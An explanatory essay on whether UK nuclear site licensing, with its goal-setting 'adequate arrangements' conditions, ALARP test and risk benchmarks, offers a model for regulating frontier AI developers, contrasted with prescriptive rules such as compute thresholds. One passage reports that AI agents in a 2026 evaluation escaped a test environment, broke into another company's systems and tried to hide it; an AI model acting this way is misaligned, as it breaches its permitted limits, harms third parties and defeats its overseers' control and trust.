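# Goal-setting licence conditions or prescriptive rules for frontier AI: the UK nuclear model examined

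## What is the difference between a goal-setting licence condition and a prescriptive rule?

Goal-setting regulation states what a company must achieve or manage and lets the company decide how. A prescriptive rule specifies the action, number, test or deadline. Most hazardous industries are subject to a mixture of the two, and the regulation of British nuclear sites leans heavily towards goal-setting. Anyone who wants to run a reactor, a fuel plant or a warhead factory in Great Britain needs a nuclear site licence, which comes with 36 standard conditions. Most of these require the licence holder (the licensee) to make and implement "adequate arrangements" for some part of safety, such as staff training, maintenance or emergencies. The conditions do not define "adequate". The licensee writes the arrangements, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects the sites,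 judges whether they are good enough.

A newer question is whether law of this kind would suit frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models change within months, so a technical requirement written for one generation may not cover the next. But a duty to do something "adequate" depends heavily on who judges adequacy, and Britain has no AI regulator with ONR's powers.

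### One duty, three wordings

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, place requirements on a spectrum from general to specific. The principle "AI systems should be safe and secure" is near the general end. A rule near the specific end would require companies to adjust every model using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues expect the right point on the spectrum to vary between requirements and to move over time.

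Requirements also differ in what they specify. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares both rules that dictate a particular action and rules that demand a particular level of performance to roadside guardrails. The second kind, usually called a performance standard, sets a measurable result and lets the company choose how to reach it. The paper's "leash" is management-based regulation, which requires a company to analyse its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan. The company can act as it chooses within reason, provided that people inside it monitor what it does.

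The theft of a model's weights shows how much the wording matters. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model where the developer cannot monitor it and, with some further work, remove the developer's safeguards.

A legislator who prefers prescriptive rules might write: "The developer shall store the weights only in encrypted form, on machines with no connection to the public internet, and shall permit no copy without the approval of two named employees." An inspector can check each item, the developer can tell in advance whether it complies, and a court would have little to dispute. But the rule covers only the routes its drafters thought of. A thief who bribes both employees, or who reads the weights out of a chip's memory while the model is running, could still steal them from a developer that has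 complied in full. Coglianese and Crum give an example of the same weakness from discrimination law. Even if a rule bans racial variables in AI tools, a model can still learn to discriminate from postal codes that correlate with race. The internet clause causes a different problem, because a model that serves paying customers has to run on machines those customers can reach, at least indirectly. The legislator would need to add an exception for such models, and then conditions on that exception.

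As a performance standard, the duty might read: "Once a year, a team of ten professional attackers with three months and a budget of £1 million shall fail to extract the weights." The developer could use any defence it likes, including ones invented after the law passed. The difficulty is in designing the test. Somebody must decide which attackers it should represent, and a foreign intelligence service has more than ten people and three months. A pass shows only that one team failed during one three-month period. Coglianese and Crum think performance tests are reasonable where an AI tool has a narrow job, such as helping a car to brake, but much harder to apply to general-purpose models with countless uses. Weight security suits such tests better than most AI risks do, because theft of the weights is easy to define, though harder to detect.

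In the style of a nuclear site licence, the whole provision would be: "The developer shall make and implement adequate arrangements to protect the weights from theft." It does not mention encryption or any number. The developer has to work out who might want the weights and how they could get them, choose and document controls, put trained people in charge of them, and revise all of this when the threat changes. If attackers find a new route, the duty already covers it without an amendment. The regulator can object if the developer fails to "make" arrangements that would stop a competent thief, or if it writes excellent arrangements but fails to "implement" them because its engineers ignore them. The developer loses the certainty of the first wording, because it cannot be sure that its arrangements are adequate until the regulator has looked at them.

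This third wording is close to management-based regulation, and most of what scholars have written about one applies to the other. The difference is the word "adequate". In its simplest form, a management-based duty requires a company to have a plan and follow it, so a company with a weak plan could comply. An adequacy requirement lets the regulator reject the plan itself. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *A guide to Nuclear Regulation in the UK* (2016) defines adequacy as the regulator's own evidence-based judgement that the arrangements meet the high standards expected of the industry in Britain and abroad. The guide also notes that the conditions contain some requirements that are more prescriptive, so the nuclear licence is not purely goal-setting.

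### How Britain came to license nuclear sites

In October 1957 one of the two reactors at Windscale, in Cumbria, caught fire. Both reactors had been making plutonium for the weapons programme, and neither ran again. As of ONR's 2016 guide, the fire was still the only British event ranked as an accident, rather than an incident, on the international scale. According to *UKAEA's first 50 years*, Nuclear Engineering International's history of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state nuclear research body, proposals for an independent inspectorate already existed, but the fire hastened its creation. The first licensing statute followed in 1959, with a Nuclear Installations Inspectorate to enforce it. Parliament consolidated the early legislation in the *Nuclear Installations Act* (1965), which still governs licensing.

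Under the 1965 Act, nobody may use a site to install or operate a reactor without a licence, and the regulator, ONR, must attach whatever conditions it "considers necessary or desirable in the interests of safety". Breaching a condition is an offence. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) points out that ONR has discretion over what counts as necessary or desirable. ONR has left most of the detail to the licensee.

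The regulator was still willing to intervene. *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that chief inspector Laurence Williams recalled an early 1970s dispute at Hartlepool during a conference for the inspectorate's fortieth anniversary. An inspector was unhappy with the design of the steam generators for two new reactors, and the inspectorate stopped construction. The redesign and modifications took nearly 18 months and cost the national electricity utility a great deal. The utility feared that inspectors might again demand changes to half-built plant, so it wanted future disputes raised earlier. This led to a new document, the preliminary safety report, which precedes construction.

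The classic statement of Britain's wider preference for goal-setting is the Robens report of 1972. Two years earlier, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work, the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, had appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review workplace safety law. According to Ashton's *Reflections on Robens* (2022), the committee counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments, and complained of "too much law of the wrong type". New regulations under the factory and office statutes took an average of five years to go from first draft to final text, and one took fifteen. Only one in six of the accidents that factories reported involved a breach of any specific regulation.

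Much of the argument rested on the last figure, which is weaker evidence than it looks. It suggests that most accidents had causes the rules did not address, but it cannot show how many accidents the rules prevented, since those were never counted. The Trades Union Congress was not persuaded at first. In its evidence it refused to accept a general duty of care as a replacement for specific requirements, and it called for more inspectors and heavier fines. According to Ashton, the committee soon dismissed that call. The unions later joined the employers' federation in pressing ministers to legislate. In *Accidents and Apathy*, a history of the report, Sirrs (2015) traces the resulting law to an ideal of self-regulation by industry.

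That law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, requires every employer to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test the nuclear industry usually calls ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Nuclear licensees have this duty like every other employer, and must also meet their licence conditions. The Energy Act 2013 created the present regulator, ONR, as a statutory corporation, and ONR took over the functions of the old inspectorate and its successors on 1 April 2014.

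### Variety as the reason for goals

The usual explanation for the licence's non-prescriptive style is the variety of sites it covers. At first the inspectorate dealt only with civil power reactors, and the law did not cover Windscale, where the fire had been. It took on fuel processing around 1970, naval dockyards that refuel submarines in 1987, the Atomic Energy Authority's research sites in the 1990s and the atomic weapons factories in 1997. Williams told the anniversary conference that no other nuclear regulator in the world covered such a wide range. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's list of licensed sites in *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) includes two power stations under construction, a uranium enrichment plant, a repository for low-level waste, old reactors being dismantled, and Sellafield, the huge former reprocessing complex that grew up around Windscale.

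A prescriptive code would need a separate rulebook for nearly every one of these. The same 36 conditions can go on every licence because each licensee meets them with arrangements that fit its own plant. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero says in *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), the government's account of its compliance with the international Convention on Nuclear Safety, that the system secures high standards "in a wide spectrum of nuclear facilities" without detailed rule-making by the regulator. ONR's 2016 guide adds that goals encourage continuous improvement and leave operators free to innovate.

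Britain's nuclear technology has changed slowly, so the speed of change explains little of why its regulator sets goals rather than detailed rules. The country's working gas-cooled reactors all began generating in the 1980s, its one pressurised water reactor followed in 1995, and the plant now under construction at Hinkley Point will be the first new one in more than 30 years. A regulator who had written a detailed code for the gas-cooled fleet in 1990 might well find most of it usable today. Robens was writing about workplaces in general when he blamed "the accelerating rate of technological change" for making detailed regulations hopeless to maintain.

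This matters for anyone who cites nuclear licensing as a precedent for AI. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied for a single design standard, since it includes tools that look for skin cancer, tools that recommend films and chatbots that will attempt almost anything. The parallel is looser for frontier developers, who are few and build fairly similar products; the variety lies mostly in how customers use the models. The stronger reason for setting goals at the frontier is the pace of change, and nuclear experience offers rather little direct evidence on that point.

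### Frontier AI and the state of the law in late 2026

Schuett and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Which systems meet this definition changes as the technology advances, making it hard to use in a statute, since a company has to know whether the law applies to it. Legislators have therefore turned to compute thresholds, quantities of training computation above which legal duties begin. The European Union's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Schuett and colleagues caution that computation is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for risk. Such a threshold is itself a prescriptive rule, even where the duties it triggers are open-ended.

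Severe risks set frontier models apart. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for Members of Parliament, describes models that make cyberattacks quicker and easier, or that could help someone engineer a virus as a weapon. She also reports the fear that a future system more intelligent than people might escape human control altogether, though she notes that experts disagree about whether such a system is possible. Some loss of control has already happened on a smaller scale. Rough recounts that in the summer of 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of a test environment and onto the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to hide what they had done. A rule that applied only on the day a company releases a model would not have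 covered this incident.

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. The Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies with the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and again in that year's King's Speech, but Rough found in October 2026 that the government had not introduced such a law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by then. The government relies on summits and on the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests new models before and after release but has no licensing role. The EU and several US states have passed AI laws, and public calls to regulate AI like nuclear power have grown. A British bill would have to settle how much to prescribe, and ministers would be borrowing from a nuclear regime that is itself changing. The Nuclear Regulatory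 Review 2025, by a government-commissioned taskforce under John Fingleton, made 47 recommendations for reforming that regime, and the government has undertaken to implement them all.

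## How do the UK nuclear licence conditions work?

The 36 standard conditions fill about 20 pages of ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), a booklet for its inspectors. They cover the whole life of a site, from marking its boundary to decommissioning. None of them contains an engineering value, such as a maximum temperature, a wall thickness or a number of pumps. The licensee supplies those values, and ONR controls them through a few clauses that recur throughout the licence.

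The handbook's wording still appears to be current after nine years. The April 2026 licensing guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists the same 36 titles in the same order and still refers applicants to the 2017 text. ONR's *LC 26* (2025), a guide for inspectors on the condition about supervising work, reproduces the handbook's version of that condition word for word. Individual licences can differ, because the 1965 Act lets ONR vary or revoke any condition at any time. For example, the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads has its own version of the condition on property deals.

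### The recurring clauses

Condition 10, on training, shows the pattern at its shortest. It has three paragraphs:

1. The licensee must make and implement adequate arrangements for suitable training of everyone on site who is responsible for operations that may affect safety.
2. The licensee must submit to ONR, for approval, whatever part of those arrangements ONR specifies.
3. Once ONR has approved a part, the licensee must not alter it unless ONR approves the alteration.

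The phrase "make and implement adequate arrangements" appears in 18 of the 36 conditions, and three more use a close variant. All 21 conditions also contain the two approval clauses, in nearly the same words.

Condition 1 defines an "arrangement" as a written document, so a licensee cannot comply by pointing to unwritten good habits. A company that promises annual refresher courses in its training arrangements and then skips a year has failed to implement those arrangements, even though no law mentions refresher courses.

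Under the second clause, ONR does not approve training arrangements by default, so the licensee can write, use and revise them without asking anyone. If ONR becomes worried about one part, such as the retraining of control room staff, it can require the licensee to submit that part for approval. Once ONR has approved it, the licensee cannot change it without ONR's agreement, even to improve it. The licensee still controls the rest of the document. ONR can therefore increase its control over one subject at one site without amending the licence or affecting any other company. It can also relax that control later, since condition 1 allows it to modify or withdraw an approval. An approved passage works much like a prescriptive rule for that site, except that the licensee drafted it.

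Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) 2026 licensing guide, a new company must have complete arrangements for eight "building block" conditions when it applies, including those on training, safety documentation, management systems and organisational capability. Arrangements for the other conditions can follow before ONR grants the licence, or before the company begins the relevant activity. ONR may also ask for a period of "shadow working", in which the applicant runs its organisation as if it already had a licence while inspectors watch how the arrangements perform.

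### Safety cases, periodic review, operating rules and staffing

Condition 14 applies the standard pattern to safety cases. The licensee must make and implement adequate arrangements for producing and assessing documents that justify safety in each phase, from design to decommissioning. The duty concerns the process, meaning who writes a safety case, who checks it and who can reject it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft of the principles that inspectors use to assess safety cases, describes a good case as one that leads from claims through arguments to evidence. In an invented example, a licensee might claim that spent fuel in a storage pond will stay cool if a pump fails, argue that either of two standby pumps could do the whole job, and offer calculations and test records as evidence. Under the draft, the owner of a safety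 case written with the help of artificial intelligence should also oversee what the AI generates and make clear to readers where it has substantially influenced the content or analysis.

Condition 15 requires the licensee to have arrangements for "periodic and systematic" review of its safety cases. It does not set an interval, and the usual ten-year interval comes from ONR's guidance and the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body. During the review, the licensee compares an existing plant with the standards that would apply to a new one, then works out which shortfalls it can reasonably put right. ONR can also direct the licensee to reassess any matter by a set deadline, without waiting for the next review.

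Condition 23 is an exception because it requires an adequate safety case, not just arrangements for producing one. For every operation that may affect safety, the case must demonstrate that the operation is safe and identify the conditions and limits that keep it safe. These conditions and limits are the site's "operating rules", and the licensee must comply with them at all times.

Suppose the calculations for the storage pond show that staff would have three days to restore cooling after a total pump failure, provided the water was no warmer than 40°C when the pumps stopped. The licensee would adopt 40°C, or something lower to leave a margin, as an operating rule. Condition 24 would then require written instructions for the staff who keep the pond below that temperature. If the licensee let the water reach 42°C, it would breach its licence, although neither Parliament nor ONR had chosen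 the number. ONR can require the licensee to submit an operating rule for approval, after which the licensee cannot change the rule without ONR's approval. ONR can also agree to suspend an approved rule temporarily.

A goal-setting licence therefore produces many fixed limits, and an inspector can check the pond's thermometer as easily as under a prescriptive code. But each limit comes from the licensee's safety case, so a licensee that wants to store hotter fuel has to redo the case, and the limit changes with it. A national limit of 40°C for all ponds might be needlessly strict at one site and unsafe at another.

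Condition 36 requires the licensee to provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources for safe operation, and to have adequate arrangements for controlling any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. These arrangements must classify changes by their safety significance and require documents that justify them. A licensee that wanted to cut its maintenance staff by a third would have to show that the remaining people could still do the safety work, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) could order it to halt the cut. The licensee judges such changes against its "nuclear baseline", a document it writes to set out the posts and skills the site needs. When a site changes hands, ONR expects the new operator to keep most of the existing staff, at least at first.

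### ONR's six powers

The conditions give ONR six formal powers, which it exercises in writing. It can specify what a duty covers, such as which arrangements the licensee must submit. It can approve a document, which prevents the licensee from changing it without further approval. It can direct the licensee to do something, and under condition 31 it can direct the shutdown of any plant on the site. It can consent to a particular step, such as restarting a plant shut down under that condition. It can notify the licensee of a decision, for instance that it considers a named supervisor unfit for the role. Finally, it can agree to relax a limit, for example by allowing a longer interval between maintenance inspections than the licensee's own schedule permits.

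### Fixed rules in and around the licence

Parts of the licence are prescriptive. Condition 13 requires the licensee to have a nuclear safety committee to advise it on safety, with at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. At least five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting, and the licensee must send ONR a full record within 14 days. Condition 6 requires the licensee to keep, for 30 years, the documents and records that the licence calls for, unless ONR approves another period. Under condition 5, it must also keep records of nuclear matter sent off the site for 30 years, or for 50 years from the date of the loss if the consignment is stolen, lost or abandoned.

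Other fixed rules come from general legislation. The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 limit radiation doses to 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year for adult workers and 1 mSv a year for members of the public. The sievert measures a dose by its likely harm to the body. Under the Energy Act 2013, licensees must report any change of 5% or more in their ownership within ten days of learning of it.

Most of these rules set numbers for things that anyone can count, such as people in a room, days, years or shares. The same number suits a submarine dockyard and a power station, and new reactor technology is no reason to change it. Dose limits concern the harm itself, but they can also be uniform because radiation affects the body in the same way whatever plant it comes from.

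Numerical requirements alone would allow a committee of seven unqualified members, so condition 13 also sets open-ended duties. The members' qualifications and experience, taken together, must enable the committee to advise authoritatively and, so far as is reasonably practicable, independently. ONR can object to any member. The licensee may reject the committee's advice but must notify ONR and give its reasons.

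A few conditions neither set numbers nor require arrangements. Condition 27 prohibits the licensee from operating a plant unless suitable and sufficient safety devices are connected and in good working order. It specifies the result but not the method. Here too, someone has to decide what "suitable and sufficient" means.

### How an inspector decides what is adequate

ONR's inspectors work from several layers of guidance. The top layer is the Safety Assessment Principles, which they use to judge safety cases. Technical assessment guides explain how to apply the principles to particular subjects, and technical inspection guides cover compliance with individual licence conditions. The current edition of the principles, ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), was last revised in January 2020 and runs to 225 pages, more than ten times the length of the conditions.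 The 2026 draft is about half as long. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), consultation on the draft ran from 27 July to 18 September, and the final text is due in December 2026. ONR has also rewritten its guidance on safety cases, replacing two documents with one, as it announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

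Most of this guidance has no legal force. In the 2026 draft, ONR uses "must" for eight fundamental principles that closely reflect law and international obligations, and mostly "should" for the rest. An inspector uses only the principles relevant to the plant, because some written for power reactors make no sense for a fuel store. A licensee does not automatically break the law by departing from a principle. ONR will consider the licensee's approach on its merits, but the licensee has to show that the result is at least as safe.

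ONR's guide to condition 26, on the control and supervision of operations, gives an idea of how an inspection works, though ONR describes the guidance as neither exhaustive nor mandatory. It suggests that an inspector sample one or two kinds of work, such as maintenance or waste handling. The inspector reads the arrangements, but the "greater test" is whether people follow them, so a licensee with a complete set of documents could still do badly. The inspector therefore also talks to managers and to the workers doing the job. An appendix lists questions for the briefing before a task, including which mistakes the team could make, what the worst outcome would be and how the team would deal with it.

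Inspectors usually judge safeguards by starting from relevant good practice rather than from first principles. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) defines relevant good practice as standards for controlling risk that ONR has recognised as satisfying the law when a licensee applies them properly to a relevant case. Best practice usually goes beyond the legal minimum. The benchmark for an existing plant is what a new design would have to meet, and the licensee must close any gap unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

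ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide from October 2025, ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice come first. They have a special legal status, which means that a company on trial that has not followed a relevant code must show that it complied with the law in some other way. Published guidance from regulators comes next, followed by other written standards, including those of industry bodies, and then unwritten but well-established practice. A regulator with few codes and little settled practice would have to do much more of the reasoning case by case. ONR accepts that good practice is less helpful in novel circumstances, where it is usually only the starting point for a more detailed demonstration.

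A licensee has no legal duty to follow relevant good practice as such. ONR restated this in a 2026 policy responding to the Nuclear Regulatory Review. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the policy describes good practice as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. However, a company that ignores it has the extra work of proving that its own method is as good.

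### The ALARP test and its arithmetic

ONR expects an adequate safety case under condition 23 to demonstrate that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The usual test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case, in which the court weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. A company may stop adding safeguards only when this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The meaning of "grossly disproportionate" remains contested, and *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) links one of the Review's recommendations to a 2011 case in the UK's highest court.

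ONR sums up the test as two questions for the licensee: what more could you do to reduce the risk, and why have you not done it? The answer should mainly be a reasoned engineering argument. ONR prefers measures that remove a hazard, then measures that reduce it, then measures that only control it. It does not consider whether the licensee can afford a safeguard, so a small company has to meet the same standard as a large one.

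A cost-benefit analysis can support the argument. In an invented example, a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cause £1 billion of harm, counting deaths, injuries and clean-up. A second shut-off valve would cut the chance to 1 in 50,000. The plant will run for another 20 years, and the valve would cost £8 million to install.

The valve lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 8 in 100,000. Multiplied by £1 billion, that reduction is worth £80,000 a year, or £1.6 million over 20 years without the usual discounting of future sums. The analyst then multiplies this benefit by a "disproportion factor", which is how far the cost must exceed the benefit to be grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 10, the company should be ready to spend up to £16 million, so it must install the valve. If the factor is 1, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the limit for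 the same valve is £1.6 million and the company can leave it out.

The courts have not fixed the factor. ONR usually refers to evidence given to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in the 1980s by John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (the general workplace safety regulator). He suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher ones. ONR starts from 10 for high risks, but it has no formula and judges each case separately. In the invented example, the decision changes at a factor of 5, which is in the middle of Locke's range.

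The result depends as much on the estimated cost and benefit as on the factor. Suppose £3 million of the £8 million was revenue lost while engineers fitted the valve. ONR would accept lost profit as a cost unless the plant was due to shut for maintenance at that time anyway. In that case the cost would be £5 million, and a factor slightly above 3 would require the valve. If the plant was certain to close in five years, the benefit would shrink to £400,000. Even a factor of 10 would then justify spending only £4 million, so the licensee could leave the valve out whether it cost £5 million or £8 million. ONR may accept arguments based on a short remaining life, but typically only when closure is irrevocably fixed and no more than ten years away.

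These calculations depend on an accident frequency that nobody can measure directly and a price for harm that people can reasonably dispute. ONR therefore does not accept cost-benefit analysis on its own. A licensee also cannot use it to reject relevant good practice unless the licensee's alternative is demonstrably at least as good. If second shut-off valves were established practice at similar plants, a factor of 1 would not excuse the company from fitting one.

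### The two numerical benchmarks

The duty to reduce risk applies however small the risk already is, but ONR does not have enough inspectors to pursue every small risk. To decide which risks to concentrate on, it uses a framework that the Health and Safety Executive published in 1992 and later extended. The framework divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million for both.

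ONR has translated these boundaries into two benchmarks for each of nine measures of risk. The Basic Safety Level separates unacceptable from tolerable risk, and the Basic Safety Objective separates tolerable from broadly acceptable risk. Three of the measures look like this:

| Measure | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death from accidents at the site, for one person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
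| Yearly risk of accidents at the site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Yearly dose to a member of the public in normal operation | 1 mSv | 0.02 mSv |

The 0.02 mSv in the last row follows from the one-in-a-million boundary. The usual international estimate is that radiation causes fatal cancer at a rate of about 5% per sievert, so a person who received one sievert would have roughly a 1 in 20 chance of dying from it. The dose that carries a one-in-a-million risk is therefore:

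0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv a year

This is about a hundredth of what an average person in Britain receives from natural sources. The 5% estimate comes largely from people exposed to much higher doses, and scientists disagree about whether risk remains proportional to dose at very low levels. If the true rate were half as high, the same risk would correspond to 0.04 mSv.

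At the same rate, a worker who received the full legal limit of 20 mSv in a year would incur an added risk of about 1 in 1,000, which matches the upper boundary for workers. The legal limit for the public, 1 mSv, corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 20,000, half the upper boundary for the public.

ONR also sets frequencies for accidents, which fall as the dose rises. In the 2026 draft, the Basic Safety Level is one a year for accidents that would give someone off the site a dose of between 0.1 and 1 mSv. The permitted frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in dose, down to 1 in 10,000 a year for doses above 1,000 mSv. The lower benchmark is a hundred times stricter in every dose band.

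The benchmarks are policy, not law, except for the levels that repeat statutory dose limits. A plant can be in the unacceptable region and still comply with the ALARP duty if its operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further. This can happen at old waste stores, which operators cannot simply switch off. ONR gives such a plant priority and asks for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as reasonably practicable. A licensee whose risks are below the lower benchmark still breaks the law if it leaves out a cheap and effective safeguard, although ONR will not normally look for such omissions.

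For security, ONR inspectors make a qualitative judgement instead of using this numerical framework. Thieves and saboteurs act deliberately and adapt to defences, so past failure rates are of little use in predicting what they will do next. Inspectors base their judgement on the state's assessment of the threat, the target's attractiveness and vulnerability, and the possible consequences. The theft of an AI model's weights would be a risk of this kind.

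The 2026 draft keeps the upper benchmark but renames the lower one the "regulatory focus level". ONR says this level is the point below which inspectors should stop seeking improvements, and that nobody should treat it as a target or objective. The change comes amid criticism that guidance and benchmarks have become rules in practice, and the UK government has promised to cut back guidance that goes beyond what the law requires of companies.

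## Why would fast-changing capabilities favour goals over fixed rules?

Whether a safety law sets goals or fixed rules, somebody has to work out what companies should do. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, treats the timing of this work as the essential difference between the two approaches. A rule's content is settled before anyone acts, while a broad standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" gets much of its content afterwards, as regulators and courts decide particular cases. The pace of change matters because it determines how long the work done in advance stays useful.

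### The cost of writing and applying a rule

A detailed rule costs more to produce, since officials have to research the subject and agree on an answer. It then saves effort each time someone applies it. Under a standard, each company has to research the question for itself, and the regulator has to examine each company's answer. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often the same situation recurs. In simplified form, a rule is the cheaper choice when:

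extra cost of writing the rule < saving per case × cases per year × years the rule stays valid

In an invented example, a detailed rule costs £2 million more to write than a one-line goal, and saves the regulator and the company a combined £100,000 per case. The rule pays for itself after 20 cases. An industry with 200 cases a year would get there in about five weeks. Five frontier developers that each release two major models a year would produce ten cases a year, so it would take them two years. If new techniques made the rule obsolete after one year, it would have saved £1 million, half its extra cost. If it lasted ten years, it would have saved £10 million.

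Fixed rules suit frontier AI poorly because they would apply to few developers and may not last. Nuclear licensing also has few cases, but a good rule there could last for decades.

The sum leaves out the harm a badly fitting rule does while it is in force. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, included that harm, using the example of when airline pilots should stop flying. The American rule barred anyone from flying a commercial airliner after their sixtieth birthday. A regulator could instead bar anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables that combine age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other measurements.

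Diver judges such wordings by their transparency (whether their meaning is clear), accessibility (whether people can apply them without much effort) and congruence (whether they produce the results the policy intended). The age limit is perfectly clear, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and may let some dangerous younger ones fly. "Unreasonable risk" looks closest to the policy, though people will disagree about what it means. The tables might be both clear and accurate, but they would be laborious to use. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 would make the age limit vague too.

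Fast change mainly damages congruence, the fit between a rule and its purpose. The pilot rule of 1982 was almost identical to the 1959 original, and pilots still aged at the same rate. A rule about AI models can fit its purpose well when officials write it and badly a year later because the models have changed. Diver points out that regulators can amend a rule that misses its target, but amendment is expensive and society bears the losses in the meantime. If the technology changes again before the amendment takes effect, the amended rule will also be out of date.

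He also expected licensing standards to be vaguer than prohibitions. A licensing decision predicts how someone will behave, usually on a large and complicated matter, and simple tests are poor predictors of that. The exceptions are licences that officials issue in huge numbers, such as driving licences, where precise tests save much work. On this reasoning, open-ended duties would suit a licence for a nuclear site or a frontier developer even if the technology did not change.

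### Compute thresholds in Europe and California

Compute thresholds are the clearest example of a fixed number in AI law. The EU rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP). California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>.

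Lawmakers had good reasons to count computation. Drawing on workshops with academics, companies and civil society groups, Toner and Fist (2023) noted in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that, for a given type of model, training computation correlates strongly with capability and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also exempts small companies automatically. Computation is also one of the few facts about a model that are available before it exists. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the Act's recitals, adds that developers should know in advance when they will cross the threshold, because large training runs take considerable planning.

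"Frontier" can refer to two different groups of models. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the cutting edge of what AI can do, a group that changes as the field advances, from models above a certain level of risk, which could include many far behind the leaders. In 2023 a single number could roughly identify both groups, but they have since diverged.

Take some invented but plausible rates of change. In 2023 the most advanced model uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for any given capability each year, and the leading developers quadruple the size of their training runs each year. After three years:

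- A model as capable as the 2023 leader needs 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 2<sup>3</sup> = 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
- The new leader uses 10<sup>25</sup> × 4<sup>3</sup> = 6.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

A legislator would have to cut the threshold to an eighth to keep covering every model as capable as the 2023 leader, or raise it 64-fold to cover only the current leaders. If the threshold stays at 10<sup>25</sup>, it misses some models that would have alarmed its drafters and covers others that are far behind the frontier.

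California's legislature faced both problems, a threshold that covers too little and one that covers too much, while drafting SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two versions of the bill. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. This second test would have covered new models that reached the same performance with less computation. The final version dropped that test and covered only models that exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have stopped covering some large models as computation became cheaper.

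Computation used after training further weakens the link between training computation and capability. A developer can let a finished model work on a question for longer, or have it make a hundred attempts and keep the best. A model trained below the threshold may then solve problems that a larger model fails to solve in one attempt. The EU threshold counts only computation used for training, so this extra computation does not count towards it, however much it improves the results.

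Developers can also change their behaviour to stay below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare it with the American requirement that banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. They expected strict duties to give AI developers a similar incentive to account creatively for computation. One obvious way is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, because training the small model can itself take little computation. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that deal with this in one setting. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), explains that developers must count the original model's computation when they work out whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model under the Act.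 The basic test for that status is much lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Such guidance closes gaps, but it also makes the rule less like Diver's simple age limit and more like his tables.

The EU allows exceptions to its numerical threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it exceptionally presents no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, lists the number of users a model has and the tools it can operate among the grounds for designation. These exceptions require someone to judge individual models, which a fixed threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

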